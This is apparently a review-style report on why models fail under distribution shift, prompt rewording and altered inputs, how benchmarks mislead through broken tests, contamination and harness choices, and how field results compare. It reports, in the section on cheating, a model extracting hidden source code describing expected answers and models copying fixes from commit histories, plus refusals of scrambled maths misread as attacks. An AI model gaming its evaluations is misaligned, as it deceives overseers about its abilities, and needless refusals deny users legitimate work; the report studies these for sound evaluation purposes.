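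After reinforcement learning, the model solved more tasks but followed the format less well, so the overall score didn't show the loss. The team think this happened because reinforcement learning didn't reward the format. Merging the specialists' parameters could also have contributed, and this can't be ruled out because the table has no separate figures for the specialists. Fine-tuning on examples from the same harness made the model follow the format better than it had before reinforcement learning.

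Comparing a model with an earlier checkpoint also helps to distinguish a skill it lost from one it never had. When the terminal stalled, the 375B model often sent one interrupt command after another instead of waiting. These loops appeared in 12.9% of attempts before reinforcement learning and 11.6% after it, so reinforcement learning hadn't caused them. The team checked terminal data from the last stage of mid-training and found 446 turns that followed unchanged output. The agent didn't wait in any of them. Fine-tuning on data with many examples of waiting reduced the loops to below 1%.

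Comparing a fine-tuned model with its starting model can mislead, because fine-tuning on harmless data also makes some behaviour worse. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore counted only the difference between the insecure and secure versions as emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* likewise pairs each harmful dataset with a harmless one, and reports capability and coherence alongside misalignment. Without those measures, a model that had only become worse at answering questions could seem to have become malicious.

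## Why do trained models fail on inputs unlike their training data?

Even a model trained with a well-chosen reward can fail under distribution shift, which occurs when the inputs it receives in use differ from its training data. These shifts take several forms, and a fix for one may not help with another.

### What can change between training and use

Let $x$ be an input and $y$ the right answer.

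| Type of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(x)$, the mix of inputs | $P(y \mid x)$ | An animal classifier trained on daytime photos has to label photos taken at night |
| Label shift | $P(y)$, the mix of answers | $P(x \mid y)$ | A flu checker built in winter stays in use in summer, when flu is rare |
| Concept shift | $P(y \mid x)$, the right answer to a given input | often $P(x)$ | "Who is the prime minister?" has a new answer after an election |

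Label shift is the easiest to correct. Say that 80% of people with flu have a fever, and 10% of people without it. If half of the winter patients have flu, the chance that a patient with a fever has it is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.8}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.1}\approx 89\%$$

In summer, when only 2% of patients have flu, the same calculation gives 14%. A checker that still gives 89% is badly wrong, but anyone who knows the summer rate can correct its output without retraining it. Covariate shift has no such correction formula, because the result depends on how the model handles unfamiliar inputs. Under concept shift, the model needs new information.

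### Why a low training error is no guarantee

Training lowers the average loss over the training distribution $P$:

$$R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

Inputs that are rare under $P$ hardly affect this average. Suppose a model always gets one kind of question wrong and everything else right. If that kind makes up 0.1% of the training data but 20% of the questions people ask, the model's accuracy is 99.9% on held-out data from the same source and 80% in use.

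Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, describe the guarantee that classical theory offers for a move from a distribution $D$ to another, $D'$:

$$|\mathrm{acc}_D(f)-\mathrm{acc}_{D'}(f)|\le d(D,D')$$

Here $d$ is a distance between the two distributions, such as the total variation distance. In the example above, that distance is 0.199, which equals the loss in accuracy. But the distributions of photos from two different cameras may barely overlap. The distance is then close to 1, and the formula allows any accuracy.

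### Shortcuts

A model can also score well by relying on the wrong feature. Suppose a classifier must tell cows from camels, and 95% of its training images show either a cow on grass or a camel on sand. A model that uses only the background scores 95% on similar images. It scores 50% on images where the background matches the animal only by chance, and 10% on a set where the background matches in one image in ten.

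More images of the same kind wouldn't stop a classifier from relying on the background. Suppose the animal's shape gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether or not the background does. When shape and background disagree, the background is right in about 68% of cases, so the most accurate classifier for this training data uses only the background.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this a structural failure, because the model that best fits the training data is the wrong one for its intended use. It cites a 2019 study by Winkler and colleagues of a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they suspected were cancerous, so the ink helped predict cancer in the training photos, but it would be missing if the software examined a patient before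 a doctor did.

Tools for inspecting language models can learn shortcuts too. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) tested an honesty probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probe scored at least 0.9997 on questions worded like its training examples but only 0.52 to 0.59 on reworded questions, so it had mostly learned the wording.

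### When the training data don't decide

In other cases, a good solution and bad ones fit the training data equally well, so nothing in training favors the good one. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on the test set but behave differently on other kinds of data.

A standard epidemic model illustrates this. Early on, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate per day and $D$ is how many days a person stays infectious. The pairs $\beta=0.3,\ D=10$ and $\beta=0.7,\ D=2$ both give 0.2, so both fit the same early case numbers. But the first pair leads to a peak with 30% of the population infected, and the second to a peak with only 4.5%.

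Neural networks have the same ambiguity across millions of parameters. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, that differed only in their random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger model, BiT, from one checkpoint pre-trained on a much bigger image collection. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

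| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photos | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Everyday objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |
| Heavily pixelated photos | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Photos with altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |

The ResNet copies scored almost the same on ordinary photos, but their scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated ones. A copy's score on ordinary photos didn't reliably predict its score on corrupted images, so picking the copy that did best on ordinary photos wouldn't have helped.

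Language models showed the same pattern. The team trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to rate how similar two sentences are. The versions differed only in their random seeds, and all had similar accuracy. For each version, the team measured how closely its associations between gender and profession tracked the real share of women in each job. That correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

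### New photos, nearly the same ranking

The best-known early measurement of distribution shift came from a very small one. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two image benchmarks, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. On ImageNet, the old and new scores fitted a straight line:

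$$\mathrm{acc}_\text{new}=1.11\,\mathrm{acc}_\text{old}-20.2$$

A model that scored 80% on the old photos would score about 69% on the new ones.

Recht and colleagues concluded that models scored lower on the new photos because those photos were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of the candidate photos, scores returned almost exactly to their original level. Chance could account for only a point or two of the drop. Researchers might also have tuned their models to the original test set during a decade of competition on it. In that case newer models should have lost the most, but they tended to lose slightly less.

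Miller and colleagues tested how widely such lines occur by training more than 3,000 models on tasks that included some from WILDS, a set of benchmarks built from shifts that arise in real applications. For satellite images from later years, a model's score on familiar data explained 98% of the variation in its score on the new data, when plotted on a stretched scale. For wildlife photos from new camera locations, the score on familiar data explained 88% of the variation among models pre-trained on ImageNet but only 54% among models trained from scratch.

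This pattern, known as accuracy on the line, has clear exceptions. In one WILDS task, models detect tumours in tissue images and are finally tested on images from a new hospital. Models that scored 95% on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of chance, to 95% on the new one. The pattern also weakened when the researchers added certain kinds of random noise to photos.

The line is consistent with the results on underspecification because it compares models whose scores differ widely, whereas the 50 copies of ResNet-50 scored within a fraction of a point of each other. A model with a large lead on the standard test will therefore usually do better on mildly different data too, but the test can't distinguish between two models with the same score. On the tissue images, even a good score was a poor predictor of performance on different data.

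### Have language models outgrown the problem?

Large language models train on trillions of tokens of varied text, which should leave far fewer inputs that are new to them. Older models were still very sensitive to small changes in a prompt. Sclar and colleagues found in 2024 that seemingly harmless changes to a prompt's format could move accuracy by up to 76 points. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat.

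Newer models do better, but unevenly. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the answers. Each figure below is the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, under the most damaging change of its kind, averaged over the six benchmarks.

| Model | Typos, spacing and missing words | Extra symbols around the prompt | Paraphrase |
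|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

Paraphrases did almost no harm to any model tested except GPT-5. They may have been unusually easy, since GPT-4o wrote them and its standardised language could suit other models. Misspelled and damaged text still caused problems for every model. Small differences between models can disappear when the wording changes. A single type of change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases.

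Step-by-step reasoning doesn't reliably prevent these failures. It cut Opus 4.5's average loss under the worst word-level changes from 2.8 to 2.4 points. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that typing errors lowered GPT-5.4's score by 14.7 points in thinking mode, a larger drop than in standard mode, although the two modes scored about the same on clean text. That test used samples of only 100 questions. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), a study of models that score how well recorded actions match an instruction, reasoning made GPT-5.1 less sensitive to wording but made Claude Sonnet 4.6 more sensitive.

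The evidence on model size also conflicts. In that study, where models scored actions from images, larger models tended to be more sensitive than smaller ones from the same family. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found the opposite on ordinary questions. It also found mixture-of-experts models more sensitive than dense models, even with similar numbers of active parameters. The two tasks are different enough that both results on size could be right.

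Scores on open-ended tasks can also depend on how the prompt is worded. *AlienBench* (2026), which has judges rate the novelty of a model's output, gave Mistral Large 4 an average of 5.16 with the original prompt and between 5.27 and 7.97 with five rewordings. This was the largest change of any model tested.

### Stable averages, unstable answers

Rewording questions can change a model's individual answers while barely changing its average accuracy. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on paraphrased factual and mathematical questions, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. Average accuracy usually fell by less than 5 points, but for up to 23% of questions, the result for the original wording differed from the most common result across the paraphrases.

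Stricter checks left the conclusions unchanged, although faulty paraphrases might explain part of the drop. People who checked a sample agreed in 92 to 98% of cases that the two versions asked exactly the same thing. GPT-4.1's average on GSM8K fell from 94.0% to 89.7%, not much more than a few altered questions could cause.

*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger numbers for eight open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. GPT-OSS-20B answered 94.8% of GSM8K questions correctly in their original form, but it answered every version correctly for only 38.0% of them.

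That second figure sounds worse than it is. A model with a 95% chance of success on each of 20 versions, with independent errors, would get all 20 right only 36% of the time:

$$0.95^{20}\approx0.36$$

The worst-case score therefore mostly reflects how many chances the model had to fail. The score matters to a business whose customers ask for the same thing in many ways, but it doesn't mean a typical rewording halves accuracy. Language models checked the rewordings, and their checks weren't compared with human judgement. When Thakur and colleagues changed which models wrote, checked and marked the questions, the average share of problems lost to at least one rewording fell from 46% to 34%.

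Some individual failures are still hard to excuse. Phi-4 correctly added up the thickness of four books. But when the same problem was reworded as a series of questions ending with the total, it replied that it didn't have enough information.

Dialect is a more serious concern than artificial rewording, because real users can't be expected to change how they speak. *Beyond the leaderboard*, an undated IBM article by Brodsky, reports research by Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University showing that models often fail when users write in dialect or informal language. The article omits the failure rates and the models' names, so it doesn't show whether current models still have this weakness.

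### Altered problems, long contexts and new tools

The gap between the strongest models and smaller open ones is widest on unusual inputs. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) disguised the text of problems from the AIME mathematics competition in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. For example, they reversed words, mixed in a second problem or wrote the letters in a zigzag. In nearly every case, they explained the rule in the prompt.

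| Model | Average loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B | 53% |

Claude's score fell mainly because of refusals, and the researchers suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attack. The open models may have failed partly because answers were limited to 32,000 tokens, and those that ran out of tokens counted as wrong. Even Gemini's score on the 2024 problems fell from 99% when the text ran back and forth along rows to 65% when the same text ran up and down columns.

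A model with a near-perfect benchmark score can also do much worse when the inputs are altered. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) asked models to predict what 684 short programs would do. GPT-5.2 was right 99.1% of the time with the benchmark's own inputs, but its accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points with altered ones. The model may have seen the original examples in training, or the altered inputs may have been harder.

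Sometimes the unfamiliar text is in the model's own reasoning. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) reports what happened when researchers inserted a mathematical error into the intermediate steps. Accuracy fell by 56% for Gemma 3 4B, 35% for Llama 3.1 8B, 7% for GPT-5.2 and 3% for Qwen3 235B. In this experiment, the larger models were better at noticing or working around the mistake.

Long contexts are another difficulty. Golikov and colleagues asked models to solve several unrelated problems in one response and graded only the last one. All the open models they tested, from 7 to 120 billion parameters, did worse on that problem than when they solved it alone, while the commercial models declined less. In the open models they examined, 10 to 16.5% of the attention in the middle and later layers went to the earlier problems. That fits their explanation that old reasoning distracts the model, but it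 doesn't prove that the attention caused the errors.

There is less evidence about unfamiliar tools. Brodsky reports that scores on SWE-PolyBench, Amazon's coding benchmark, dropped sharply outside Python, but again names no models. Fine-tuning taught the 375B K2-Horizon model to follow its terminal harness's format, but that is weak evidence of how it would handle a tool it hadn't seen.

### Which remedies beat plain training?

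Training on more varied data has the best record of improving performance on unfamiliar inputs. BiT, which was trained on a much larger image collection, scored 10 points higher than ResNet-50 on ordinary photos and 26 points higher on objects in unusual settings. BiT is also a bigger network, so not all of the gain can be attributed to the data. Miller and colleagues found that pre-training on ImageNet changed the relationship between models' ordinary scores and their scores on new data for wildlife photos, but not for satellite images, where it helped on new data only as much as the ordinary score would predict. For the tissue images, strong augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images) reduced the variation between models but didn't remove it.

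Instruction tuning similarly helps language models. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* found that almost all instruction-tuned models were less sensitive to prompt changes than their base models. But *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* cites earlier work in which tuned models still did worse on valid instructions phrased in ways they hadn't seen.

Group-robust training attacks shortcuts more directly. Instead of the average loss, it lowers the loss of the worst-off group $g$:

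$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\mid g\big]$$

In the cow and camel example, the background model is wrong on 5% of all images but on 100% of those with a mismatched background. The shape model is wrong on 10% of both groups. Plain training produces the background model, while group-robust training produces the shape model, whose error on the usual test is 5 points higher. Group-robust training requires someone to identify the groups in advance. It also works poorly for networks large enough to memorise every training image, because the loss is then near zero in all groups. Sagawa and colleagues showed this in 2019, and got large gains for the worst group only after adding strong limits on memorising.

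Methods designed for data from new sources often lose their advantage over plain training when all are tuned with equal care. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared a range of these methods with plain training in this way, and none clearly beat it overall.

Ensembles, which combine several trained models, are most useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs, which can make the models disagree. Pairs of ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 25% of ordinary photos but on 51% of photos of the same kinds of objects in unusual settings. Disagreement can't reveal a shortcut that all the copies learned, because they would all make the same mistake.

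A related method for language models is to ask a question in several wordings and take a vote among the answers. In Faghih and colleagues' tests, voting raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on reworded GSM8K questions from 89.7% to 93.6%, close to its 94.0% on the original wording. On MATH-500, a harder set, voting reached only 90.9%, compared with 94.4% on the original wording. Voting uses several answers per question, so a fair comparison would be a vote among the same number of answers to one wording.

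Finally, a model can adapt while in use. The flu correction is a simple case, and it is exact if only the rate of flu has changed. Other methods update the parameters using the model's own predictions on new inputs, which is risky when those predictions are confidently wrong. For example, a classifier that relies on backgrounds would become more confident in its wrong labels if it were updated on photos with mismatched backgrounds.

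Language models can adapt from examples in the prompt, without any update to their weights. Models given one worked example were substantially less sensitive to the prompt's format than models given none. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) cites work in which the order of examples mattered much less when there were hundreds of them. But in Romanou and colleagues' tests, extra symbols around the prompt were particularly damaging when the prompt contained examples, lowering accuracy by up to 27%.

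### Is wider data enough?

On an optimistic view, a model trained on nearly everything people write rarely gets truly new inputs. Paraphrasing barely affects Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 does only slightly worse on disguised problems, both of which support this view. Text written in a zigzag is presumably rare in any training set, so GPT-5.4 probably didn't need to see each disguise many times. It could combine the stated rule with skills it already had.

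The pessimistic view is that there are too many rare kinds of input for the training data to cover. If a kind of input has probability $p$, the chance that it never appears among $n$ training examples is about $e^{-np}$. With a billion examples, a case that occurs once in a hundred million is almost certain to appear, but one that occurs once in ten billion has about a 90% chance of being missing. If there are a billion different kinds this rare, together they make up a tenth of all inputs, and ten times as much data would still leave over a third of them unseen.

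Those missing cases matter less when the model can work them out from what it knows. It can often do so when a rule connects them to familiar problems, as in the disguised mathematics, but not when the case is an arbitrary fact, such as the birthdays in Kalai and colleagues' account of hallucination. Wider training data also doesn't help when the answer to a question changes after training ends, unless someone retrains the model or gives it the new information.

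The evidence so far suggests that at least the strongest models cope with ordinary changes of wording. The evidence that they cope with damaged text or unusual layouts is much weaker, so developers can't assume that a model which handles rewording will handle these too. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, lost a third of its accuracy when the same letters ran down the page instead of across it.

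## What do benchmark scores leave out or get wrong?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Developers use benchmark scores to find out whether a model copes with unfamiliar inputs and to compare it with competitors. The score depends on the model's ability, but also on the choice of tasks, mistakes in the marking, what the model saw in training and the software that runs it. These other factors can make a model look better or worse than it is.

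### Does a maths test measure mathematics?

A test has construct validity if its results support claims about the ability it is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can measure directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model can do well on AIME problems and still struggle with larger numbers.

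Whether a benchmark is valid depends partly on what its scores are used to claim. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of school mathematics, but they are more cautious about using it to measure logical reasoning, partly because the questions also require reading comprehension.

Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks published at leading conferences up to 2024. About 78% of the papers defined the ability they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 53% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, meaning that the benchmark measures the ability it claims to measure. The percentages are approximate because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. The review excluded benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

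### How much of a score is luck?

Only 16% of the benchmarks in that review came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, although the basic calculation is short. If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ tasks right, the 95% interval is roughly

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 80% on 500 tasks has a standard error of 1.8 points and a 95% margin of error of 3.5 points, so the confidence interval runs from 76.5% to 83.5%. This treats the tasks as a random sample from a larger pool of similar ones. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks.

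A second model that scores 83% on a different sample of 500 tasks might be no better, because the margin of error on the difference is 4.8 points. The comparison is more precise if both models attempt the same 500 tasks. Suppose the second model solves 30 tasks that the first one fails, and fails 15 that the first one solves. The difference is still 3 points, but its margin of error falls to 2.6. Developers therefore allow much better comparisons when they publish results for each task.

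Scores on small tests depend a lot on chance. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard maths problems from the research group Epoch AI. Its top difficulty level, Tier 4, has 41 private problems, according to counts in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, so each is worth 2.4 percentage points. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a score of 88%, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* later claimed 98% for that model. On 41 problems, that is 36 correct answers against 40. If two equally good models differed on only four problems, there would be a one in eight chance that the same model solved all four.

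### Tests that reject correct answers

The formula assumes the marking is right. In coding benchmarks it often isn't, because software marks each answer by running tests written for another purpose.

In SWE-bench, a model has to fix bugs reported in open-source Python projects without seeing the tests used to check its fix. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a second review, in which at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs.

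They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the tasks, was a test that required details the task never mentioned. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, so any working solution that gave the function another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features the task didn't describe. One task described a single bug, but its tests came from a code change that had fixed three.

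The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 had trouble with, and amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full set. A model that failed those 82 and solved everything else would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was already 80.9%, so further improvement in models would have been hard to see.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Among the same set of suspect tasks, reviewers assisted by AI agents found 200 broken ones and human engineers found 249. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an independent audit in which 15 to 24% of the tasks were judged unsolvable. Unsolvable tasks are only some of the broken ones, since a task can also be broken because it is too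 easy.

Some of the broken tasks must be passable. The best models had reached 80.3% on the public tasks, or 587 passes, but only 531 tasks were sound by the lower count of faults, so at least 56 of those passes were on broken tasks. Some tests checked so little that incomplete fixes could pass, and a model might also guess or remember the details that an overly strict test requires. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking site Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

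Benchmark problems can contain errors, even when mathematicians write them. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. By June, Epoch had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together made up 42% of the original set. Scores then rose for all models, and their ranking stayed similar.

### Questions the model has already seen

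Another weakness of SWE-bench is that its bugs and their fixes are public, so training data can easily include them. This is called contamination. OpenAI first noticed signs of it when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In one case, the hidden tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning included the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

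OpenAI looked for contamination more widely by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, for up to 15 turns each. GPT-5 had access to the real fixes, so in the worst cases of contamination another model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. All three models could reproduce parts of some tasks or fixes almost word for word. Gemini did this for one task when given only the task's ID number.

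This proves that the models had seen those tasks, but it doesn't show how many points they gained as a result. The 31 near-impossible problems are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had risen over the previous six months. That is only a hint of the effect, because GPT-5.2 may have solved some of the 31 by guessing well, and memory may also have helped with ordinary problems. OpenAI reports evidence that models do better on problems they have seen, but doesn't say by how much.

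Another way to detect contamination is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether scores fall. Bean and colleagues cite significant drops on new questions modelled on GSM8K, and think contamination is the likely cause. But scores can also fall because the new questions are harder, as Recht and colleagues found with their new ImageNet photos. Contamination can also lower scores. When GSM8K questions leaked into Marin's training data in an unusual format, the model did worse on the standard version.

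Benchmark designers can keep questions private, or put a distinctive string in the files so that developers can filter them out of the training data. With private questions, people still have to trust whoever can see them. For example, OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

### One model, two scores

On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the model received two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3. This is a set of puzzle games whose rules a player has to discover, and the score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for two harnesses and six levels of reasoning effort:

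| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, which OpenAI calls compaction. Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. With the Standard harness, it scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little, and ARC Prize doesn't explain why.

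OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had shown the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with preserved reasoning and compaction both enabled. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

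OpenAI argues that evaluators should use the settings its customers use, which is reasonable for someone deciding whether to buy the product. ARC Prize wants to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, so it needs a common harness, even if that harness suits some models badly. It now publishes results from both setups.

Comparing scores across harnesses is a mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that people widely compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's Standard harness score of 7.8%. TNW admits that its own launch coverage did the same. The proper comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still an eightfold increase.

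*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* notes that OpenAI announced two FrontierMath scores for each of its older models o3 and o3-mini, one of 10% or less and the other of 25% or more. When Epoch ran o3-mini itself, the model scored 11%.

### The best of 27 tries

A company can also improve its score by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. In Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, this is the main complaint about Chatbot Arena, a public ranking built from users' votes. Users see answers from two anonymous models and choose the better one. A formula turns the votes into ratings $R$, so that the chance of model A beating model B is

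$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

Singh and colleagues found that the Arena let some companies test variants privately and withhold the results. They counted 27 private variants from Meta leading up to the Llama 4 release. To see how much luck could affect a score, they entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069. Four other models ranked between them.

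Each of those ratings had a margin of about 20 points, so chance easily explains the gap. With that margin, a company testing 27 identical copies could expect the best one to score about 22 points too high. Real variants differ in quality, which makes the highest score higher still. Singh and colleagues simulated this, but their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 from 20 in another, so it doesn't reliably show the size of the effect.

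Choosing the best variant is ordinary product development if the company then releases it, and the score is misleading only to the extent that it reflects luck. The problem is worse when the public gets a different model. In April 2025, Meta advertised Llama 4 Maverick with an Arena rating earned by an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version people could download. LMArena, which operates the Arena, changed its rules and said Meta should have made this clearer. It rejected the later study's charge of unfairness, arguing that every company could submit variants and some had chosen to submit more.

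Several researchers on the study work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena, and they disclose this. They also tested the effect of training on Arena data. When they increased its share of a model's fine-tuning mixture from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefit on other tasks was limited. A company with plenty of Arena data could therefore climb the ranking without making its model much better at anything else.

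### When a model cheats on its test

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, could not measure its ability reliably. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test suite as over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

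METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR then calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
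| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The rule for scoring cheating can greatly change a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. Without the chance to cheat, it might have solved any number of those four, so its honest success rate lies somewhere between 30% and 70%. Discarding the four gives 50%, but this assumes that they were no harder than the rest. In METR's case, discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several informative long tasks.

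The K2 Team audited Terminal-Bench and found a much smaller effect. Counting suspected hacks as failures lowered the score by about 3 points. A time horizon is more sensitive to this choice because it depends heavily on a few long tasks.

METR doesn't consider any of its three figures robust. It also notes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

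### Why the scores still carry information

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, based on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend. The main defence of benchmarks is that agreement among many tests is harder to dismiss than the result of a single test, which can mislead.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies a standard idea from the social sciences. If several tests measure the same ability, their scores should rise and fall together across models. They should also agree less with tests of other abilities, or they would only be measuring general quality. A simple version of this model writes the score of model $i$ on test $j$ as

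$$x_{ij}=\lambda_j\theta_i+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the test reflects it, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is everything else. If the errors of ten similar tests are independent and equally large, averaging the scores makes the error about three times smaller.

Scores on different tests sometimes do agree. Singh and colleagues report a correlation of 98.6% between ArenaHard and the Arena itself, though both use the same sort of prompts. On ImageNet, scores on new photos closely followed scores on the old ones. But averaging doesn't remove errors that many tests share. A company that trains on material close to many public benchmarks could raise all of those scores together, and they would still agree.

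Some benchmark errors understate what models can do. Overly strict tests lower coding models' scores, and wrong answer keys in FrontierMath lowered scores in mathematics. With the official ARC-AGI-3 harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored a third of what it could reach.

The FrontierMath correction also suggests that models' ranking can stay the same even when errors badly distort their scores. A stable ranking is more useful to a buyer choosing between two models than to a developer who needs to know how often one will fail. Even a corrected score gives that developer only a starting point, because fewer than one in ten of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks.

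## How well do models do in real work, compared with their test results?

Field studies mostly find that models help less than their test scores suggest. Sometimes the model makes more mistakes outside the test. In many of the newer studies, the model performs about as well as expected, but people don't use its answers, or the work it speeds up has to wait for a slower step that the test left out.

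### Hospital alarms and eye scans

Epic Systems, an American company that sells patient-record software, released a model in 2018 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Researchers judge such models by the AUC, the chance that a random patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. Epic reported values of 0.76 to 0.83, but in 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan measured 0.63 across about 38,000 hospital stays. The model raised an alarm in 18% of the stays but missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases.

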